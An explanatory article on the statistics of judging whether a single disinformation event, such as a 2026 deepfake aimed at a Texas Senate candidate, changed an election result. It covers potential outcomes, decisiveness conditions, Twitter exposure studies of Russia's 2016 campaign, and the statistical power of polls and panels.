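# Inferring whether one disinformation event changed a single election result

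## What it means for one event to change one result

A disinformation event is the release, on a specific date, of deliberately false or deceptive material, such as a forged document or a fake recording that appears shortly before a vote. When the vote is close or the winner is a surprise, journalists, losing candidates and sometimes courts want to know whether the event changed the result. Political scientists and statisticians have several methods for estimating how such events affect votes. All of these methods are limited because nobody can rerun the election without the event.

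A recent case is the 2026 United States Senate race in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an X account posted videos of a man who said that the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when Talarico was a schoolteacher in San Antonio. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man on screen, that the footage was "very bad AI" and that Talarico had never mistreated him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the videos reached more than 850,000 people on the first day. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers linked the videos to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long history of making fake whistleblower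 videos.

Two weeks later Talarico won with 55.1 percent of the vote to 43 percent for the Republican, state attorney general Ken Paxton (Radcliffe, *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton*, 2026). Talarico led by 12.1 points, or 1,196,376 votes (5,447,080 to 4,250,704). Texas results become official only at certification, a routine process that typically takes weeks (Votebeat, *Texas elections aren’t official until they get certified. Here’s how it works*, 2026). Certification may change the totals slightly, but no ordinary correction could substantially reduce a lead of that size.

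The video attacked Talarico, so if it had changed the winner in the direction the operation wanted, Paxton would have won. Paxton lost, so that didn't happen. The video may still have changed Talarico's margin of 12.1 points. Without it, he might have won by the same margin, by 14 points, or, if the video angered more people than it persuaded, by only 11. The vote count is equally consistent with all three.

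If Paxton had won by a point, the same caution would apply in reverse. The vote totals alone could not have confirmed that the video caused its target's defeat, because the target may have been losing already. It would still have been easy to blame the video, as it was to blame the fake recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election when its target lost.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. For any unit, such as a voter, a county or a whole election, let $Y(1)$ be the outcome if the event takes place and $Y(0)$ the outcome if it does not. The effect of the event on that unit is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Once the event has taken place, we can observe $Y(1)$ but never $Y(0)$, and if it does not take place, the reverse holds. Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.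 Better data collection does not remove it, because the missing outcome never happened.

The counterfactual $Y(0)$ is what would have happened in the election without the disinformation event, with everything before the event unchanged. Everything after the event can differ, and in Texas much of it would have. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing the monitoring company NewsGuard, reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation to users the next morning. Without the video, there would have been no such answers and no fact checks. Nor would Talarico's spokesman have replied that powerful people "can't beat James Talarico with the truth", as quoted in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The chatbots' answers may have lost Talarico votes, and the reply may have won him some. The net effect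 on the margin combines these losses and gains.

Someone could ask what would have happened if X had deleted the posts within minutes, or if Storm-1516 had never existed. These are different counterfactuals and can have different answers. People who disagree about whether "the Russians" or "the deepfake" mattered are sometimes answering different counterfactual questions.

Holland described two ways around the fundamental problem. The first is to assume that two units are interchangeable, as an engineer does who heats one of two identical metal rods and treats the other as a record of what would have happened without the heat. This assumption fails for elections, because no other state in 2026 was identical to Texas except for the video. The second is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. Researchers can show a video to a random half of 4,000 volunteers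 and compare the two halves, which is a fair comparison because chance decided who saw the video. They can randomize voters in this way, but not the 2026 Texas Senate election, because there is only one.

### Authorship, votes and the winner

People debating such cases in public tend to conflate three questions: who ran the operation, how many votes it changed, and whether it was decisive, meaning that a different side would have won without it. Evidence about one of these questions seldom helps answer the others.

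The Texas evidence on authorship is fairly good. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that the accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 content, and that the video resembled clips the network had aimed at Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in 2024. According to MPR News, he concluded that the videos were "likely" products of the same network. Graphika made its own attribution within a day and with "high confidence", according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). But even proof of who made the videos would not reduce the uncertainty about how many Texans changed their minds.

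To find out how many votes the video changed, researchers would need to know who saw it, who believed it, and what those people would otherwise have done. Journalists often use a view count instead, which is a poor substitute. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the figure as 850,000 people, but YAC News gives it as 850,000 views, citing the threat intelligence company Alethea via the *New York Times*. One person can account for several views. Neither version separates Texans from everybody else, or people who watched from people who scrolled past. The figure also leaves out people who encountered the accusation through a chatbot, a friend, or copies that stayed online after X removed the originals. Although 850,000 is about 8.6 percent of the 9.9 million Texans who voted, the share of the electorate the video reached could be higher or lower.

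Whether the video was decisive depends on both the number of votes it moved and the margin. Even if Russia was behind the video and the target lost, Russia did not necessarily pick the winner, because the target may have lost for other reasons. A win for the target doesn't show that the operation had no effect, only that any damage was smaller than the lead the target would otherwise have had.

### The condition for a decisive event

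The relation between votes moved and the winner fits in one line. Let $M_1$ be the winner's lead over the runner-up in the actual count, and $M_0$ the lead that the same candidate would have had over the same rival without the event. A negative $M_0$ means that the winner would have lost. The net effect of the event on the margin is

$$\Delta = M_1 - M_0 .$$

The event was decisive if $M_0 < 0$, and substituting one line into the other turns that into

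$$\Delta > M_1 .$$

In words: an event is decisive when its net effect on the margin, measured in the winner's favour, exceeds the observed margin. (This leaves aside exact ties. With three or more strong candidates, one has to check the condition against each rival, because the person who would have won need not be the person who came second.)

In Texas, $M_1$ is 12.1 points in Talarico's favour. If the video hurt him, $\Delta$ is negative and the condition cannot hold. The video could have been decisive only if it backfired and gave Talarico more than 12.1 points, or about 1.2 million votes, which is logically possible but hardly plausible.

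The number of voters an attack must affect to change a result depends on how they respond. A voter who switches between the two leading candidates moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. A supporter who stays at home moves it by one. Overturning a lead of 1,196,376 would therefore take 598,189 switchers, or about twice as many supporters staying at home.

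Texas has had much closer races. In 2018 the Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost to the Republican senator Ted Cruz by roughly 220,000 votes (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). He would have won if a little over 110,000 Cruz voters had switched to him. A fake video that cost the Democrat a net 250,000 votes would decide a race like that one. In 2026, even if it deceived the same number of voters, it would cut the Democrat's lead from about 1.45 million to 1.2 million, and few people outside the campaigns would look for its effect.

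### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes between asking for the effects of a cause and asking for the cause of an effect. In Dawid's standard example, one person has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would help. Another took aspirin for a headache, feels better, and wonders whether the aspirin was the reason. A good clinical trial mostly answers the first person's question, but it leaves the second person in some doubt because headaches also go away by themselves.

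A legislator considering a ban on deepfakes in the last weeks of a campaign is asking about the effects of a cause, which here means how such videos generally affect votes. A defeated candidate who wants to know what caused their loss is asking about the cause of an effect. Even extensive research on the general question may not settle a particular case.

Suppose researchers could study 200 comparable elections, with a fake video released in 100 of them at random, though no such experiment will ever be possible. The targeted candidate loses 50 of the 100 elections without a video and 55 of the 100 with one. Ignoring chance variation, the average effect of a video is five extra defeats per 100 elections. Even so, researchers couldn't tell from these results whether the video was the reason any particular one of the 55 candidates lost.

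If such videos never help their targets, they turned five victories into defeats and changed no other results. The chance that this candidate is one of the five is 5 in 55, or about 9 percent. But the videos may instead have turned 30 victories into defeats and, through backlash, 25 defeats into victories. The totals would still be 50 and 55, but the chance that a video caused this candidate's defeat would be 30 in 55, or about 55 percent. Statisticians call this chance the probability of necessity, and the average effect alone does not determine it.

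Unlike a headache, an election has a margin that can be measured. If two candidates lose after similar videos, one by 15 points and the other by a tenth of a point, the narrow loser has a much stronger claim that the video changed the result. Knowing the margin can rule out many such claims, as it does in Texas, but establishing one also requires a figure for $\Delta$ in that particular electorate and fortnight. An average from other elections, or from volunteers in an experiment, is at best a guide to that figure.

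### Unfair comparisons and noisy ones

Nobody observes $M_0$, so every estimate of $\Delta$ relies on a comparison with other voters, other places, or the same place at an earlier date. The comparison may be biased or too noisy to be useful.

Confounding is the main source of unfairness in comparing people who saw a video with people who didn't. It occurs when something influences both whether people see the video and how they vote, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. People who follow accounts hostile to Democrats were probably more likely to come across the Talarico video, and they were already more likely to vote for Paxton before it existed. A survey that found Paxton far ahead among people who had seen the video would therefore be no evidence that it worked. A larger survey would only measure the same misleading gap more precisely.

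Comparing a place with its own past avoids that problem, but other things change over time too. Donald Trump carried Texas by 13.7 points in 2024 and Talarico won it by 12.1 in 2026, a swing of almost 26 points towards the candidate whom the video attacked. Nobody would credit the video with that. Radcliffe points to huge leads in the big cities, gains in once-Republican suburbs and a recovery among Latino voters in South Texas, where Talarico's campaign had invested heavily in Spanish-language media. Ted Cruz blamed, among other things, evangelical Christians who did not turn out as they had before. Cobler adds Paxton's impeachment in 2023 and a Republican Party divided over his nomination. With all these changes, the video could have reduced Talarico's margin by one or two points without any visible sign in the result. If the state had instead moved two points towards Paxton, there would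 have been just as many rival explanations, but people would have been much more tempted to ignore them.

Polls are noisy because they question only some voters, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. It accounts for sampling error but not for confounding. To judge whether an event was decisive, researchers have to compare the interval with the winning margin as well as with zero. Suppose a study estimates a net effect of 1 point, with an interval from −1 to 3, in an election won by half a point. Those figures are compatible with a decisive event, no effect at all, or a small backlash.

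Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and it is often very low for small shifts in opinion. If two separate polls each question 1,000 people in an evenly divided race, one before the event and one after, the sampling error on the lead is about 6 points either way in each poll and about 9 on the change between them. If the event truly cut the lead by 2 points, enough to decide a close race, such a pair of polls would show a statistically significant change only about 7 times in 100, occasionally in the wrong direction. Raising that to 80 times in 100 would require about 39,000 people in each poll. A finding of "no significant effect" from polls of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that the event had no effect.

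## Exposure studies: who saw a campaign and whether their votes moved

An influence operation can move the votes only of people it reaches, directly or indirectly, so researchers usually begin by asking who saw the material. In Texas, news reports disagreed on whether the figure of 850,000 counted people or views. Similar confusion surrounds the best-known case, the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign before the 2016 US presidential election. Employees of the agency, a St Petersburg organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans on social media. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump against Hillary Clinton and to deepen political divisions.

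### Counting the audience

Published figures for the Russian Internet Research Agency's audience differ mainly because they measure different things over different periods. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compares the two platforms' own figures and adds an estimate for Twitter users.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
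|---|---|---|
| 126 million (Facebook) | Users who could have seen the agency's content | Two years |
| 288 million (Twitter) | Views of the agency's posts | 1 September to 15 November 2016 |
| 32 million (researchers' estimate for Twitter) | American users with at least one of the agency's posts in their timelines | Eight months before the election |

The 288 million views outnumber the country's 245 million adults. The true number of views was probably higher, since Twitter later identified more of the agency's accounts and never updated the total. Twitter also gave a figure of 1.4 million for likes, retweets, replies and other direct engagement. Eady and colleagues describe this as a number of interactions, but Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, describe it as a number of users. Either way it understates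 the audience, because most people who read a post don't react to it.

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that 21 percent of American adults, or about 51 million people, used Twitter in 2016. Eady and colleagues reconstructed the timelines of a survey panel and found at least one post from the agency in 63 percent of them. Applying that share to the 51 million users gives the estimate of 32 million. Facebook had roughly 3.5 times as many American users, so its figure of 126 million suggests that the agency reached a similar share of its users, though over a longer period.

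The 32 million includes anyone exposed to even one post in eight months, so the total doesn't show how much each person saw.

### Linking timelines to voters

Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University and a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that his research centre already had a panel survey running during the 2016 campaign. The panel's members had shared their Twitter account names, so when Twitter later released the agency's posts, the researchers realised that they could match the posts to those accounts.

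The survey company YouGov questioned the 1,496 respondents in April 2016 and again at the end of October, then asked them after the election whether they had voted and for whom. The researchers listed the accounts each respondent followed and collected everything those accounts had posted or retweeted in the eight months before the election. They searched the resulting 1.2 billion posts for material from the accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

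These data record potential exposure, because Twitter never told researchers which posts appeared on whose screen. Someone who follows 10,000 accounts but logs in once a month will miss almost everything. Tucker therefore treats the counts as a ceiling on what people saw in their timelines. The method does capture retweets, which by election day accounted for 75 to 80 percent of exposures. Most respondents encountered the agency's posts through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, so a study of the agency's own followers would have missed most of the audience.

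Questioning people before the election also avoids a weakness of surveys that start afterwards. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, discuss a widely cited post-election survey of 2012 Obama voters. Those who believed false stories about Clinton were less likely to say they had voted for her. The stories may have put them off, but people who had already turned against Clinton may also have been more willing to believe the stories. The survey also could not establish that respondents had heard the stories before they voted.

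### A very uneven audience

One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the agency's posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. The study's totals imply an average of roughly 30,000 exposures for each of those 15 people. The least exposed 90 percent averaged about ten each over the eight months.

People who already leaned towards Trump were the most exposed. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the agency's posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. This limits how many votes the posts could have switched, though they could still have encouraged Trump supporters to turn out.

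Eady and colleagues also found that during the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline had about 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The average of 4 is misleading because a few people received so many of the agency's posts, while the median respondent received none.

The comparison makes a large effect less likely but can't rule one out, because a striking false story might influence a reader more than a hundred routine headlines. To look for an effect on votes, the researchers had to check whether people with more exposure changed their minds more.

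### Measuring change within each person

A direct comparison of how exposed and unexposed people voted would be badly confounded, since strong Republicans were both more exposed and more likely to vote for Trump. Eady and colleagues instead compared each respondent's vote with the same person's preference in April. Their main voting measure has three values:

- +1 for someone who preferred Clinton to Trump in April and then voted for Trump
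- −1 for someone who preferred Trump to Clinton in April and then voted for Clinton
- 0 for no such change

Call this score $D_i$ for respondent $i$, and let $E_i$ be the number of the agency's posts in that person's timeline. In outline, the regression is

$$D_i = \alpha + \beta \log(1 + E_i) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ describes how the change in preference varies with exposure, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything the model leaves out. A lifelong Republican who preferred Trump throughout scores 0 regardless of exposure, so stable partisanship isn't counted as persuasion. The logarithm reduces the weight of extreme cases, so 30,000 posts count only about four times as much as ten. The researchers also ran the analysis with a yes-or-no measure of exposure and got essentially the same result.

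To express the result in votes, they used the model to predict each person's change in preference with their actual exposure and with none, then averaged the differences. The estimated effect on the Trump vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The central estimate is a slight loss for Trump, but zero is well within the interval.

Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't remove confounding that arises during the campaign. Someone who warmed to Trump over the summer might have started following pro-Trump accounts, which then passed on the agency's posts. That would make exposure look persuasive even if the posts had no influence. The scoring could create a bias in the other direction, because respondents who already preferred Trump in April could score only 0 or −1, and the heaviest exposure was among strong Republicans. A second model, which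 accounted for April preferences directly, gave equivalent results, so this scoring problem probably does not explain the finding.

Eady and colleagues call the absence of confounding "a strong assumption" and say they cannot confidently interpret the relationship as causal. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises the same concern about who saw the material.

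### What a null result can rule out

A non-significant result may reflect low statistical power. Researchers can use equivalence testing to check whether the data are precise enough to rule out effects large enough to matter.

The researcher chooses a bound $b$, the smallest effect of interest, and then tests whether the data reject an effect of $b$ or more and, separately, whether they reject an effect of $-b$ or less. If both tests reject at the 5 percent level, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between $-b$ and $b$. The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error at its own end.

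Eady and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 measures of political attitudes, including respondents' positions on tariffs and a border wall and how far apart they thought the candidates were. They set the bound at 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary) and could reject larger effects for 17 of the 18 measures.

The interval for votes excludes a gain for Trump of more than 0.78 points, but it includes a gain of half a point, which could still decide a very close state.

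### Scaling the upper bound to Wisconsin

Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. Eady and colleagues call this his closest margin, but Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer. Wisconsin is still a useful threshold because Clinton needed all three states to win. The upper limit of 0.78 is not directly comparable to Trump's margin there, even though the two figures are almost identical.

The 0.78 refers to net switches from Clinton to Trump per 100 respondents. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the limit has to be doubled. It also applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21 percent of adults. If the campaign affected nobody else, and Twitter users made up the same share of voters as of adults, the largest effect on the national margin within the interval would be

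$$2 \times 0.78 \times 0.21 \approx 0.33 \text{ points}.$$

That is less than half of Wisconsin's margin. But the calculation treats all respondents as voters, and an election margin is a share of votes cast. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler put 2016 turnout at 54.7 percent of the voting-age population. If the panel's members voted at that rate, 0.78 net switchers per 100 respondents would mean 1.43 per 100 voters, and the bound would rise from 0.33 to 0.60 points. People who join survey panels tend to vote more than others, so the right bound is probably between those two figures.

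The bounds on the margin also depend on the choice of interval. A conventional 95 percent interval, calculated from the same estimate, would extend to about 0.97 instead of 0.78. The two bounds would then be 0.41 and 0.74 points. Both are still below 0.77, though the higher one is only slightly below it.

The conversion also depends on how the researchers score a change. Their broader voting measure also gives +1 to someone who preferred Clinton in April and then stayed at home or voted for a third party. That change reduces Clinton's total by one vote but adds nothing to Trump's, so doubling every point on this measure would overstate the possible change in the margin. The central estimate on the broader measure was −0.4, again slightly against Trump.

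The calculation depends on three further assumptions:

- **No spillover.** It treats people who did not use Twitter as unaffected. In reality, a user could repeat a claim to a spouse or a colleague. If the average effect on non-users were half as large as the effect on users, the simple bound would rise from 0.33 to 0.94 points, more than Wisconsin's margin. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018), in *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, found that, relative to earlier years, the Republican vote share in 2016 was as high or higher among the groups least active online. That is awkward for theories in which direct online exposure explains Trump's gains, but it doesn't measure what non-users heard from other people.
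- **No confounding.** It treats exposed and unexposed people as if their preferences would have changed in the same way without the posts. If exposed people would otherwise have moved towards Clinton, the estimate understates the help the campaign gave Trump.
- **The same effect in Wisconsin as nationally.** Wisconsin has a little under 2 percent of the country's population, so a proportionate sample of 1,496 would include fewer than 30 people from the state. An effect there between 1.3 and 2.3 times the national upper bound would have been enough to equal the margin, depending on which turnout assumption one uses.

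Under these assumptions, the study's findings make it unlikely that the Twitter posts decided the outcome in Wisconsin. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler cite other evidence that supports this conclusion. In a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments, the average effect of campaign contact on voters was zero. They also cite an estimate that one additional television advertisement changes the votes of only one to three people in every 10,000 who see it.

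### Facebook, hacked emails and the news

The conclusion covers one part of a much larger operation. Facebook had far more American users than Twitter, and Eady and colleagues had no comparable data on what their respondents saw on Facebook. They also did not study the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked during the campaign. News coverage of those emails could have affected even voters who had never used social media.

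US media outlets also cited tweets from the agency's accounts as the reactions of real Americans, according to special counsel Robert Mueller's report, which Hendrix quotes. A person who read such a tweet only in a newspaper would count as unexposed in the Twitter data. If the coverage influenced exposed and unexposed respondents equally, comparing them would miss its effect.

Tucker accepts that one well-placed tweet might have led to a major news story, but he argues that anyone making this case should compare the story with all the other coverage voters saw during a long campaign. This comparison is a reasonable check on exaggerated claims, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the same interview, Tucker points out that a tiny number of changed votes could have altered such a close result.

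Some public summaries overstated the study's finding. One from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, said in a subheading that the Russian accounts "didn't change attitudes or voting behavior". The study found only that there was no detectable relationship. The summary also warns that other parts of the Russian campaign may have had an effect, and that years of debate about Russian interference may have damaged trust in American elections.

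### Evidence from trolls and untrustworthy websites

Bail and colleagues had already studied the agency's influence on Twitter, but a year after the election. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. They identified people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, including those who followed one or whose friends mentioned one. After excluding anyone who had interacted before the first survey, they compared 44 people who first interacted between the surveys with 1,106 who did not.

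They measured six outcomes:

- feelings about the opposing party
- willingness to mix socially with its supporters
- self-described ideology
- opinions on political issues
- the number of political accounts a person followed
- the share of those accounts that matched the person's own party

None showed a significant effect. None was a vote, either, so the study cannot supply an estimate of $\Delta$ for any election.

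With only 44 people in one group, the comparison could easily have missed modest effects. A simple test on groups of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, more than twice the bound that Eady and colleagues used. Bail and colleagues also examined a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, which gave them 213 people who had interacted with the accounts and 1,017 who had not. These larger groups would lower the detectable effect to about 0.21 standard deviations. They again found no significant effect, but the only outcome available was a five-point scale of political ideology.

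Guess, Nyhan and Reifler instead studied websites that often published untrustworthy news. Their record of exposure was better because 2,525 respondents had installed software that logged the web pages they opened between 7 October and 14 November 2016. An estimated 44.3 percent of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site during that period. Articles on these sites made up 5.9 percent of the average person's reading on news sites. The 20 percent of people with the most conservative reading habits made 62 percent of the visits.

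These people opened the pages and spent an average of 64 seconds on each untrustworthy article, compared with 42 seconds on articles from sites that focused on serious news. But the main data covered only laptops and desktop computers, and did not include what people read in their Facebook feeds without clicking.

The results on voting were much less precise than those on exposure. Equivalence tests could rule out only effects of at least 10 points on support for Trump and 9 points on turnout. A 9-point effect on support for Trump among just a quarter of adults would raise his overall support by more than 2 points, nearly three times Wisconsin's margin. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler say that their findings neither support nor refute the claim that false news won the election for Trump. The study is good evidence that exposure was low, but it provides hardly any evidence that the effect on votes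 was small.

A later study shows that the correlation between exposure and attitudes can be misleading. *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (Guess, Lockett and colleagues, 2020) combined browsing records with an experiment during and after the 2018 midterm campaign. People who visited untrustworthy websites trusted the media less than other people did. In the experiment, however, reading a randomly chosen false political article did not reduce trust in the media compared with reading a neutral story about food. Distrust may have led people to the websites, rather than the websites causing distrust, although one article is much less exposure than months of reading.

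The experiment increased both belief in the false claims and people's stated intention to vote. Intention to vote rose whether the article favoured the reader's party or its opponents. If turnout rose equally on both sides, the effects on the margin could largely cancel out. The researchers expected the increase to be short-lived, and they measured intentions before an election, not votes.

### Exposure studies since 2025

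Most recent studies of new platforms and operations measure online behaviour, and none of those below measures votes. The longest comparison covers web browsing. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found less exposure to untrustworthy websites in 2020 than in 2016, even though their list of such sites was more than three times as long. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026) reports newer results that Ross Dahlke presented at a conference in June 2026. The share of Americans who visited at least one such site fell from 44 percent in 2016 to 26 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2024. Visits to problematic AI-generated sites rose between 2020 and 2024 but remained rare. These figures don't show that exposure to false material fell overall, because people may also have seen it in apps or chatbot answers, as some did in the Texas case.

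Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026), in *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, tried to estimate how much seeing posts that expressed a view about Europe or Russia made X users more likely to express that view later. They used a method designed to allow for unmeasured confounding, and the estimated effects were consistently positive. But only about 7 percent of the X posts were in Romanian and 3 percent in Russian, while about three quarters were in English, so many of the people in the data were probably not Moldovan voters.

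Other recent studies measure outcomes other than votes. *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling!* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) modelled likes, shares and comments on misleading posts. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) tested pro-China TikTok videos in an experiment and measured attitudes to China and viewing time. Respondents spent longer on videos by pro-China influencers than on comparison videos from popular, mostly American accounts. Viewing time may help explain how an operation finds an audience, but it cannot be converted into a change in an election margin.

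The newest study concerns Storm-1516, the group that researchers linked to the Talarico video. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described the study to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Warren and Linvill tracked 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, most of them about extravagant purchases. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with words such as "yacht" or "Cartier" before the stories appeared, so the researchers could count those combinations afterwards. In the week after each release, the story accounted for an average of about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

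Because the starting point was near zero, this is unusually good evidence that the operation changed the conversation. It doesn't measure how many people believed the stories, since a post mocking the yacht claim can contain the same keywords as one spreading it. Linvill argues that changing what people talk about is the operation's main purpose, and that it can influence policymakers even if few people change their minds.

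The Clemson method needs only counts of posts, but repeating Eady and colleagues' design would require a panel of consenting voters and a record of what each could have seen. Access to X data has become more expensive and complicated since 2016, and many of the tools researchers now use to monitor the platform provide totals without the text of most posts. For a video released two weeks before an election, the panel would also have to exist before anyone knew the video was coming.

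## Polls and panel surveys around a dated event

Surveys of the whole electorate can pick up effects that exposure studies miss, such as those that reach voters through the news or conversation. If an event has a known date, researchers can compare voters' intentions before and after it, including those of people who never saw the material.

Pollsters can question two separate samples, one before the event and one after. They can also run a tracking survey, interviewing new people every day, or a panel survey, interviewing the same people again.

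### Two separate polls

The simplest method subtracts a candidate's share in a poll before the event from the share in a poll after it. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, show that the bias in this comparison is the sum of four parts:

- differences between the people who answer before and those who answer after
- anything else that changed opinion between the two polls
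- changes in opinion before the event because people expected it
- differences in how honestly or carefully people answer

Voters don't know that a fake recording is coming, so expectation should matter little. But a politician who hears of a coming scandal may try to limit the damage in advance, which would affect the first poll. The other three parts can be large.

Sampling error comes on top of any bias. Let $p$ be a candidate's share of the vote and $n$ the number of people in each poll. The variance of each estimate is $p(1-p)/n$. The variances of two independent polls add up, so the standard error of the change between them is

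$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

A change is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true change, $\delta$, and 80 percent of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, $\delta$ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} .$$

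In an even race, $p$ is 0.5 and the numerator is 3.92. A change of 1 percentage point ($\delta = 0.01$) moves the margin by 2 points if the lost votes go to the rival, and detecting it takes about 39,000 people in each poll. Detecting a change of 0.2 points takes about 980,000, or 25 times as many, because the formula squares $\delta$.

### Tracking surveys and unexpected events

A tracking survey can show when opinion began to change, which two isolated polls cannot. Its most careful form is the rolling cross-section, in which interviewers contact each person on a randomly chosen day, so people interviewed on Monday should resemble those interviewed on Friday.

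When an event happens to fall during an ordinary survey, researchers can treat people interviewed before it as a control group and people interviewed afterwards as a treatment group. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes this method and reviews more than 40 studies that use it, on subjects including terrorist attacks, political scandals and a flu epidemic.

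The method depends on two assumptions. The first, excludability, is that the interview date affects answers only through the event. This assumption is violated if another event happens on the same day, if a trend was already under way, or if someone timed the event strategically. For example, a partisan news outlet can publish a damaging story on the day it will hurt most. Even if a fake recording surprises every voter, its makers may have chosen the release date because of the state of the race.

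The second assumption, ignorability, is that the people interviewed before and after the event would have given the same answers on average if it had not happened. This is doubtful because interviewers reach some people sooner than others. In 18 of the 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later. Those interviewed early were more often older, less educated or out of work. Even rolling cross-sections showed some such differences, because people assigned to a given day can still refuse or be out.

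False positives are common when researchers estimate an event's effect by comparing people surveyed before and after it. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, on survey data from 40 countries. A test at the 5 percent level should give a false positive 5 percent of the time, but the usual methods did so more than twice as often. The main causes were changes in who answered as the survey went on and trends in opinion over time.

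The method can also miss real effects. If an event falls halfway through a survey of 2,000 people, the formula above gives 80 percent power only for changes of 6.3 points or more in a candidate's share. If only 100 interviews remain after the event, that threshold rises to about 14 points. Researchers can reduce the influence of trends by using only interviews from a few days either side of the event, but this leaves even fewer people to compare.

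### Asking the same people twice

A panel needs far fewer people because most voters don't change their minds within a few weeks. Score each person +1 for moving to a candidate, −1 for moving away and 0 for staying put. If a share $s$ of the panel moves in either direction, the variance of the scores is $s - \delta^2$, which is very nearly $s$ when the net change is small. The required number is then

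$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \times s}{\delta^2} .$$

The table takes $s$ as 3 percent, a figure from a study of the 2012 US presidential election described below.

| Change in vote share | Change in the margin, if the votes go to the rival | Two separate polls | Panel with 3 percent switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 39,000 people in each | 2,400 people |
| 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 980,000 people in each | 59,000 people |

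The panel of 1,496 people that Eady and colleagues used to study Russian tweets would be too small to detect even a 1-point change. The required sample also grows if more people switch their choice. In a Pew Research Center study during the 2016 US campaign, 11 percent of voters reported a different choice after the election from the one they had given in August or October. With that much switching, detecting a 1-point change would take about 8,600 people.

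These figures are enough to detect a change in the panel, but not to attribute it to the event. Researchers would also need a comparison group to show how opinion would have moved without the event. With 3 percent switching in each of two equal groups, detecting a 1-point difference between them takes about 4,700 people per group, or 9,400 in all. Finding a suitable group is harder than paying for the interviews, because few voters miss a national scandal. Those who do probably follow politics less, so comparing them with everyone else reintroduces confounding.

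The first interview can also influence answers in the second. Bertoli and colleagues note that people may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, especially if the interviews are only days apart. A panel would then understate the event's effect. A longer gap reduces this problem but leaves more time for unrelated news to affect people's answers.

### Swings in who answers

Suppose an electorate is split evenly between two candidates, and 10 percent of each side's supporters agree to answer polls. One candidate then has a terrible week. Nobody changes sides, but that candidate's supporters are discouraged, and only 8 percent of them now answer. The next poll will show the candidate behind by about 44.4 to 55.6 percent. The 11-point deficit comes entirely from differential nonresponse, meaning that one side became less willing to answer than the other, and a larger sample would show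 the same deficit.

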